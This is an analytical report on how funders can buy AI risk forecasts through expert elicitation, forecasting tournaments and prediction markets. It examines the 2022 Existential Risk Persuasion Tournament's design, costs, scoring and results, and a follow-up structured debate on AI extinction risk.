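# Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets for AI risk: what funders get for their money

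## What a funder is buying, and how to judge it

AI risk forecasting means putting probabilities on harms that AI systems might cause, from a damaging cyberattack next year to human extinction by 2100. Foundations and governments want these probabilities to help them decide how much to spend on AI safety and how much on pandemics, nuclear weapons or other problems. AI developers increasingly need them too. The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls for companies with the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define those methods.

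An insurer can price car accidents from past accidents, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count, so a funder who wants a number has to buy judgment. There are three established ways to do this. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities, and the reasons for them, from specialists. A forecasting tournament is a contest in which many people give probabilities on the same questions and earn scores or money for accuracy. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read roughly as a probability. A newer option is to ask an AI forecasting system.

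### One question, bought three ways

Suppose a foundation wants to know whether, by 2030, AI will cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

If the foundation commissions an elicitation, much of the work happens before anyone states a probability. Staff choose the domain experts, split the question into parts that experts can sensibly judge, give the experts some training in probability and then interview them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used the method since the late 1970s, mainly for air pollution rules, and its *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) treats documentation of the experts' thinking as an important part of the process. The foundation pays for the experts' hours and for the people who organise them, and receives a small set of probabilities with an account of how each expert reached them. The main constraint is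 the supply of experts. Participants in a workshop run by Jackson and colleagues thought that useful estimates require people who know both the hazard and AI, and that such people are very rare.

A tournament needs questions worded so that a stranger could settle them, because the organisers have to score people by the result. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put this question to its participants. As a persuasion tournament, it also paid for arguments that moved others towards better forecasts. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that the median answer was 0.35% among 30 AI experts and 0.01% among 88 superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in earlier contests, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

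In a market, the foundation provides a market subsidy instead of asking particular people for forecasts. It expects to lose this money, which gives informed people a reason to trade. A very similar contract already exists on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to fall within three months. It stood at 5% with only about 600 units of play money behind it, so a few traders could set that price without much thought.

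AI risk is also a difficult subject for prediction markets. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that a "yes" bet on human extinction can never pay, since no winner survives to collect, so traders have a reason to bet "no" whatever they believe. Asking about smaller catastrophes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One commenter on the Manifold contract thought that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, adds that a long-dated contract ties up a trader's capital until it resolves.

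| | Who gets paid | For what | What the funder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation | Domain experts, and the staff who question them | Hours of structured judgment | A few probabilities, each with documented reasons |
| Forecasting tournament | Participants, through fees or prizes, and the organisers | Accuracy and, in a persuasion tournament, useful arguments | Many forecasts on the same questions, written rationales, and scores once questions resolve |
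| Subsidised prediction market | Traders who know better than the current price | Moving the price towards the outcome | A price that changes as news arrives, usually with few reasons attached |

The answers above range from 0.01% to 5%, a factor of 500. Different wording and a thin market probably explain part of that. But the two groups in the tournament answered the same question in the same months and still ended up a factor of 35 apart. A funder needs some basis for preferring one group's answer to the other's.

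### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's superforecasters in 2022 gave a probability of 9.3% to the result that AI systems went on to achieve on MATH, a test of mathematics problems. Their score on that question is (0.093 − 1)², or about 0.82. The domain experts gave 21.4%, which scores 0.62. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

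One bad score proves little, since events with a 9.3% chance should happen about one time in eleven. It also helps to check which scale a project uses. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) defines the Brier score on a scale from 0 to 2, and the statistician Aldous notes that tournaments use this doubled version. The same 9.3% forecast scores 1.65 on this scale when the event happens.

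The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. To see why, let the true chance be p and the reported probability q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is luck, which no skill can remove. The term before it is the penalty for error. It is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters score worse on average if they overstate or understate their confidence.

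The logarithmic score is also proper. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is infinite for someone who called an event impossible that then happens. Karger and colleagues prefer it for existential risks because it responds more strongly to differences among very small probabilities, which barely change the Brier score. If the true chance is 3% and someone says 0.4%, the error adds 0.0007 to an expected Brier score that would be 0.029 even with a correct forecast.

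Calibration is a narrower property. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because someone who gives every question the overall base rate will be calibrated without telling the funder anything about which events to worry about. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* therefore breaks down the Brier score with a separate component for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

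Most projects report a group's median, the middle forecast when all are ranked. Combining forecasts usually helps, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual participants. But the median ignores how extreme the outlying forecasts are. If five people say 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.4% and the mean is about 4.4%. A funder whose spending should rise with the risk has reason to care about the 20% forecast, and ought to ask for the whole spread. The domain experts' median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

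### Why catastrophe estimates resist scoring

The superforecasters' median on that extinction question was 0.38%. The question will resolve once, in 2100, and the forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives.

Suppose, generously, that forecasters had 100 comparable and independent questions, each with a true chance of 3%. The probability that none of the 100 events happens is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true chance were 0.4%, that probability would be 67%. Seeing no events would therefore favour the 0.4% view by about 14 to 1, but a funder who then dismissed the 3% view would still be wrong one time in twenty if 3% were right. A single question on which nothing happens favours the lower view by only 1.03 to 1, so telling the two views apart takes on the order of a hundred questions. For the 2030 question, where the medians were 0.35% and 0.01%, the same 5% standard requires about 850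 (own calculation).

Real questions about AI are not independent, since one burst of progress can settle many of them together. Even with independent questions, it is hard to rank forecasters in an ordinary tournament. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* compared a simulated perfect forecaster with noisier ones on independent events whose true chances lay anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the difference was statistically significant less than half the time.

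The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that a good record on everyday questions cannot show that someone's forecast of a rare catastrophe is reliable. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another also knows it but never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that, under the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second. The number is that high largely because the two forecast different events, so differences in luck outweigh the difference in accuracy. If both answer the same questions, as in any tournament, the number drops to something like a hundred thousand (own calculation). No tournament comes close to that, so their conclusion still holds.

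Not everyone agrees that governments should therefore ignore such numbers. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends stated probabilities as a way to hold people accountable for their predictions and as a complement to scenario planning. This defence works best for events close enough that the forecasts can be checked. For distant events, Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes to check it against, yet the model is meant to help avoid those outcomes. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median forecast, removes the need to wait for outcomes, but it measures agreement with that group rather than accuracy about events. For long-run risks, then, a funder can mostly inspect only the reasoning behind a forecast.

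### Reasoning that can be checked

An outsider can check several aspects of the depth of forecasters' reasoning. Did the forecasters write rationales, the reasons behind their numbers? Did they name cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change their estimate of the long-run risk? Did they say how that estimate would change under stated conditions? Can each side restate the other's case in terms the other side accepts?

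Rationales let readers see when the reasoning behind a forecast is thin. Narayanan and Kapoor read those from the 2022 tournament and found few signs of quantitative models and a good deal of speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster. They could do this only because the organisers published the rationales along with the median forecasts. Karger and colleagues also propose scoring each rationale by how much it reduces its readers' squared error. If a rationale moves a reader from 20% to 40% on an event that then happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and the rationale scores 0.28. Like any accuracy score, this one can be calculated only for questions that resolve.

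The same paper uses a made-up example to contrast a good crux with a useless one. Learning that AI systems had become strong at software engineering by 2030 raises the forecast probability of explosive economic growth by 2045 from 10% to 45%. The forecast is 15% whether or not the Boston Red Sox have won the World Series. "Value of information" means how much a person expects such an answer to shift their estimate of the long-run risk.

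Conditional forecasts can show what a disagreement is about. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully and cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the domain experts' from 2% to 6%, which narrows the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement seems to concern what such systems would do once they exist, so a funder who paid only for better forecasts of arrival dates would do little to resolve it. Sarma and colleagues want conditional questions for a more practical reason. An official who hears that some event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

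The cheapest of these checks is to have each side write out the other's argument, then ask the other side whether the account is accurate. If it isn't, the two groups may have misunderstood each other, and the gap between their medians is harder to interpret.

### What it costs, and per what

The price of any of these projects covers payments to participants, project staff and overhead. Payments to participants include fees, prizes and the part of a market subsidy that traders win. Staff recruit people, write questions, settle disputes about resolution and analyse the results. The platform or host organisation's overhead includes software, legal work and management. Participants also give unpaid time, which doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. On Metaculus, where people mostly forecast without pay, 329 forecasters answered a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would kill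 at least 95% of humanity. If each spent 15 minutes on it, they gave about 80 hours of unpaid work to that one question.

Published budgets rarely separate payments to forecasters from staff costs and contractors' overhead. Karger and colleagues put the cost of FOCUS, a counterfactual forecasting programme at IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, at tens of millions of dollars from 2018 to 2021. Without a breakdown, that total gives little idea of what a smaller version would cost.

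There is no agreed measure of what a funder gets per dollar. The forum essay *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* leaves precise claims about the costs and effects of particular methods to future work. A rough measure is cost per useful forecast, which is the total project cost divided by the number of forecasts that are relevant to a decision and come with a record or reasons that can be checked.

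The cost per forecast depends heavily on the divisor. Suppose a project costs $500,000 and has 100 people answer 50 questions. It costs $100 per individual forecast, or $10,000 per question. If only ten of the questions bear on something the funder might do and come with usable rationales, the cost per useful forecast is $50,000. All three figures are correct, so readers can't interpret a cost per forecast unless they know both the numerator and the denominator.

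"Bears on a decision" is the hardest part to apply, because even an important forecast may not change what anyone does. Participants in the 2022 tournament also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters and domain experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. A foundation with a small grant to place could have acted on that without paying anyone to narrow the gap. A government weighing costly limits on AI development would need the gap narrowed, and a credible move from 3% towards 0.4%, or the other way, might be worth more to it than the tournament cost.

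## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The tournament that produced many of these figures is one of the best-documented purchases of AI risk forecasts. Its original budget, design and forecasts are public, and the organisers have since compared some of the forecasts with what happened. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, planned it with the economist Ezra Karger and the decision psychologist Pavel Atanasov. It ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change as well as AI.

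Part of the tournament's funding came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on existential risks. In their report on that round of grants, *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues expected the main benefit to be credibility with outsiders. They thought the best available estimates were those of the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* put existential risk from AI over the next century at one in ten. People who would dismiss one philosopher's guess might take a tournament associated with Tetlock more seriously.

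### From solo forecasts to mixed teams

More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Some published accounts swap these numbers, but only this version fits the completion figures. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of the project's 2023 working paper with its 2025 journal article, quotes the article's count of 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who finished. With starting groups of 89 and 80, those counts give the dropout rates of 19% and 51% that one reader cited in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

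In the first stage, participants worked alone, giving probabilities and their reasons for them. They then joined online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the third stage, in which the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. In the last stage, the mixed teams exchanged arguments with each other before participants made their final forecasts.

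Participants first forecast alone, which left a record of what each person thought before hearing anyone else. Because the two kinds of participant met only in the third stage, an analyst can also tell whether someone changed their forecast after talking to like-minded colleagues or after meeting the other side.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

The organisers promised accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. Such prizes are impractical for questions about 2100, so the organisers relied on reciprocal scoring for those.

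Suppose the organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams A and B. The five members of B put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 6%, so their median is 0.5%. One member of A predicted that B's median would be 1%, missing by 0.5 percentage points, and another predicted 5%, missing by 4.5 points. If penalties are based on squared error, the second person's is 81 times the first's, and the organisers can calculate both the same day.

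In their 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues use game theory to explain why predicting other people's opinions should encourage forecasters to think about the truth. The members of team A can't see team B's forecasts, but they know that B has the same evidence and the same task. If they expect B to study the question carefully, their best guess at B's forecasts is whatever they conclude from studying it carefully themselves. When both teams reason this way, nobody gains by doing anything else.

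But other arrangements are just as stable. If both teams know that the usual answer is 5%, everyone can write 5%, score perfectly and skip the work. Karger and colleagues therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. The tournament's background material on AI may have undermined that aim, because it listed seven earlier estimates and four of them were exactly 5%.

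Reciprocal scoring can reward effort, familiarity with other people's arguments and the ability to notice when one's own view is unusual. It also gives quick feedback. In earlier experiments by Karger and others, asking forecasters to predict each other often produced forecasts as accurate as asking them about events directly, but the questions in those experiments resolved soon. The method can't reward someone for correctly spotting a danger that everybody else has missed. If that person believes the risk is 5% and expects the other team to say 0.5%, they can expect to earn more by answering 0.5%. The design paper's remedy is to ask for both the person's own forecast and a prediction of the other team's, but paying for accuracy on the second doesn't test the accuracy of the first.

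Participants who most accurately predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the reciprocal score, the median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Perhaps better judges see less risk. But most participants gave low estimates, so anyone with a low estimate who assumed that others agreed would also have scored well. A funder who weighted forecasts by reciprocal score would cut the estimate by a factor of about four on weak evidence.

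Paying for persuasion raised a similar problem. Under the plan that Bergal and colleagues summarise, mixed teams would have earned more the further their written case moved the other team's experts towards the superforecasters' median. This assumed in advance that the superforecasters were right. By the time of the tournament, the bonuses went to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well. That scheme favoured no particular answer, but it still depended on agreement.

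### What $572,000 covered

Bergal and colleagues give the budget as $572,000, of which the Long-Term Future Fund paid $200,000 and another donor paid $372,000. The unit cost varies quite a lot depending on the unit chosen (own calculations).

| What the $572,000 is divided by | Cost of each |
|---|---|
| 169 people who started | about $3,400 |
| 111 people who finished | about $5,200 |
| 172 forecasting questions | about $3,300 |
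| 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025 | about $15,100 |

The 172 questions cover 59 topics, apparently because many topics required forecasts for several dates. Neither number shows how many questions would matter to a particular funder. A foundation interested only in AI would have paid for many forecasts on other subjects, such as hydrogen prices and nuclear warheads.

These figures are probably too low, because the budget was for a smaller project. The 2021 plan had 30 questions, 10 long-run and 20 short-run, which would have cost about $19,000 each. The later call for participants offered $2,000 to $10,000 a person, depending on effort and accuracy. Paying the minimum to all 169 participants would have taken $338,000, or 59% of the budget, while paying the maximum to just the 111 who finished would have taken $1.1 million. It isn't clear how much the dropouts received, and no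 final accounts are public.

The remaining money had to cover staff, software, a survey of the general public, a working paper of more than 750 pages and the accuracy prizes. Members of Founders Pledge, a network of entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity, funded the 2022 design paper separately. Because the $572,000 budget excludes some costs, it is a minimum estimate for a repeat.

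Participants' time was a large part of what the money bought. The call for participants asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, or 36 to 48 hours. If everyone who finished gave that much time, the project collected 4,000 to 5,300 hours, and its total cost works out to roughly $110 to $140 per hour.

### The forecasts on AI

The main disagreement was over human extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster put the probability at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For extinction by 2100 from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, they were 9% and 20%.

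Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe this century (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. Their rationales give some idea of why they considered extinction so much less likely than catastrophe. Some argued that killing everyone would be a very hard logistical problem, and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places. Outsiders can examine this argument and see that it does little to address the worry that humans could lose control of their future without dying out, an outcome the tournament didn't ask about.

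The organisers report that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. In ratios, however, their gap on nuclear extinction was nearly as wide as their gap on AI extinction. The experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, a sevenfold difference, compared with eightfold for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Part of the gap on AI may therefore come from general differences that better arguments about AI would not remove, such as how dangerous people think the world is or how they use very small numbers.

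The choice of participants probably contributed too. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Half of the experts then dropped out. One commenter suspected that specialists willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody has tested that, but the experts' 3% estimate is clearly not equivalent to a poll of AI researchers.

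The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In the accompanying survey of the public, people who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%. People who answered in odds, and saw a different set of examples, gave 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute wrote that the size of this effect surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still far exceed the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

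### Why so few people changed their minds

Before the tournament, the organisers expected discussion to bring the groups' views closer together. It mostly didn't, even among the most active participants and even though people could earn money by persuading others.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the working paper, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had adjusted their probabilities exactly as the evidence warranted. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when the prospect of being embarrassed by the outcome is more remote. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how much AI risk other people saw.

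The overestimates are good evidence that worried participants misjudged the rest of the field. The other pattern is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Confirmation bias would also affect people who think the risk is negligible, and they would have even less reason to fear an embarrassing outcome.

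The format may have made participants less willing to revise their forecasts. The process resembled the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. But in the tournament, participants could see each other's forecasts early on and were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. The journal article acknowledges that this "may have been a mistake", since people find it easier to back down in private, and suggests keeping judgments anonymous in all four stages next time.

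Several participants have described the tournament, and they complain mostly about time. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. At that rate the 59 topics would take almost 90 hours, twice what the call for participants had asked for. This participant's team-mates were about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames", and their replies often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. Another wanted to set up calls because they had never had a productive disagreement of this kind in a comment thread.

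Other participants were harsher. One recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Another saw forecasts that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A biology expert admitted to copying the prevailing view on AI, and found that the rules against sharing dangerous information made it hard to contribute on biology. These accounts come from people who chose to comment, and others remembered good discussions in the later stages. But the criticisms are consistent with the dropout figures, and they suggest that many of the 169 forecasts on a given question got little thought.

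The persuasion stages ran for nearly three months. One superforecaster, who was more worried about AI than most, thought a couple of weeks would have been enough. This participant would have dropped most of the 59 topics and argued about the few points that mattered, such as how suddenly AI might go from human level to far beyond it. The institute later tried something close to this in a smaller debate about AI alone.

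Participants who changed their forecasts didn't always make them more accurate. Experts started well above superforecasters on the cost of the most expensive AI training run, then lowered their forecasts after discussion. The final medians for 2024 were $65 million for experts and $35 million for superforecasters. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4, released in early 2023, had already cost about $60 million by one rough estimate. One argument for low forecasts had been that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. A funder who read the rationales in 2022 could have asked an AI company whether that was still true.

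The stalemate also weakens the organisers' earlier case for the tournament's benefits. The 2022 design paper describes a hypothetical policy adviser whose unaided choice would cut a 10% biological extinction risk to 8%. Better forecasts, questions, explanations and policy estimates would multiply that two-point reduction by 1.3, 1.1, 1.25 and 1.2 respectively, bringing the risk down to 5.7%. Karger and colleagues call these numbers guesswork, and the factor of 1.25 for persuasive explanations now looks especially doubtful. Without it, the risk would fall only to about 6.6% (own calculation).

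The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in the summer of 2024. According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators asked whether showing earlier estimates had anchored participants and whether dropout had biased the results. They also criticised the lack of training, the methods for combining forecasts, and confidence intervals that failed to capture the real uncertainty. The intervals measure how far a group's median might shift if the organisers had recruited other similar people, not how unsure each forecaster was or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

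The authors did not reply to the evaluations in writing, but the journal article comes with data and code and adds the discussion of Delphi. *Deep Analysis*, which carries a warning that its content is unverified, finds no new statistical tests in the article and less about dropout than in the working paper. It also describes the journal's own reviewers as the more likely reason for the changes.

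### What the first 38 outcomes showed

The institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, although the design paper had predicted that superforecasters would do better. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did much better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

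Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
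| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no event gives an average Brier score of about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts (own calculation). Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

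If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If one burst of progress caused all four, they count as a single observation and the odds are closer to 2.5 to 1. The true figure is somewhere between, probably towards the lower end. The Olympiad question also slightly favours the experts. It asked when AI would win gold, so forecasters who expected slow progress could not have been proved right by 2025. However, leaving it out barely changes the ratio between the two averages.

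Climate technology shows why the experts didn't win overall. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in the first field and less accurate in the second, so a funder can't conclude that experts are better at forecasting technology in general.

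The cheapest way to improve accuracy was to take the median forecast, which gained about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one kind of participant over the other. But even the median did not beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule that assumes nothing will change. Individual forecasters beat neither. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Simple rules are hard to beat on such questions, and they cost almost nothing. A funder should therefore ask for a trend line first and pay forecasters only for questions where the trend seems likely to break or where no trend exists, as with human extinction.

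### Does a good record say anything about 2100?

The organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold a particular view of the long run. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

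In this tournament, giving more weight to people who had been right before would have left the long-run estimates about where they were. This weakens a common reason for hiring superforecasters to estimate existential risk, which is that a good track record deserves more weight on questions that nobody can score. A funder who pays extra for a track record should spend the extra money on questions that resolve in the next year or two, though even there the superforecasters did no better than specialists working in their own fields.

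The tournament's results do not rule out a link between short-run skill and long-run judgment. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to reach statistical significance (own calculation), so a modest link could easily have gone undetected. Most participants had also passed some kind of selection, which leaves less variation in skill and makes a link harder to detect.

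The short-run questions also did little to separate the two sides. The working paper found that the participants most concerned about AI and those least concerned agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. When both sides make the same forecasts for 2024, the outcomes can't show which side is right about 2100. Forecasts for the AI benchmarks did differ widely between experts and superforecasters, but each of those groups included people with very different views of the risk. More questions of the same type would help rank forecasters more accurately but do little to settle the argument about extinction. It seems better to fund the search for questions that the two sides answer differently.

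People have used the results anyway. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics. It calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating that danger, but warns that they may be wrong and that the two groups disagree substantially. The tournament also influenced a later grant programme for forecasting.

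The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views of existential risk, a closer test than the one in 2025. One AI question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. Someone will also have to settle these questions and pay the remaining accuracy prizes eight years after the tournament ended.

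## Structured debate and expert interviews about AI risk

When the results of the 2022 tournament came out in July 2023, some readers blamed the format for the stalemate over AI. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a few months of debate, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a smaller, more intensive project on AI alone that April and May. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's position fairly and then agree in advance on what evidence would move each side. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project's methods and results.

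### Eight weeks and about 1,200 hours

The project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other 11, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended or approved the experts in this group. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart superforecasters and AI researchers are in general.

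Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

For eight weeks the participants debated on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Staff turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and chose four questions for about an hour's work.

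The institute asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the maximum paid time, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Multiplying each median by 11 gives a total of roughly 1,200 hours (own calculation). At the 2022 tournament's overall cost of about $110 to $140 per hour of participation, the project would have cost $130,000 to $170,000. This estimate is probably too low, because staff gave each participant far more attention than in the tournament, including about 35 hour-long moderated calls.

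The groups ended almost as far apart as they began. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the debate explains little of this. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, at least at first, which doesn't necessarily mean they were less worried. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary similarly found the project's focus on extinction confusing, because they thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

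On a call, one sceptic said there was about a 50% chance that events of the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their forecast must already be too low, so they multiplied it by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, but admitted they had very little logic for the second increase.

### Did the two sides misunderstand each other?

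Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might fail to understand each other's arguments, expect different things to happen by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or reason differently about the world in general.

To test the first explanation, they asked all participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched well. Sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for AI to cause extinction, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory with little evidence behind it. The concerned participants attributed the same arguments to them. Sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group worried about fast progress, the technical difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (the alignment problem), and commercial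 pressure on developers to be careless.

The report's executive summary calls this moderate evidence against a misunderstanding, while its conclusion calls it strong. "Moderate" seems right, because the organisers judged how well the lists matched themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Listing an opponent's main arguments is also a fairly easy test of understanding.

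The project tested the misunderstanding theory better for the sceptics than for the concerned participants. The organisers gave the sceptics essays making the case for AI risk and arranged three question-and-answer sessions with specialists, and the sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned participants. It is therefore hard to argue that these superforecasters were unmoved because they hadn't heard the arguments. The concerned participants had less exposure to the sceptics' case, though they summarised it well.

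The dispute went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. The sceptics' estimate was about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, but the groups were still 31 points apart.

### Measuring what a question is worth

To find out whether different expectations for 2030 explained the gap, the organisers needed a way to measure cruxes. Value of information (VOI) takes account of both how likely a person thinks an event is and how much it would change their mind. An event is a poor crux if the person is sure it won't happen, even if it would change their mind completely, or if it is likely but would change nothing.

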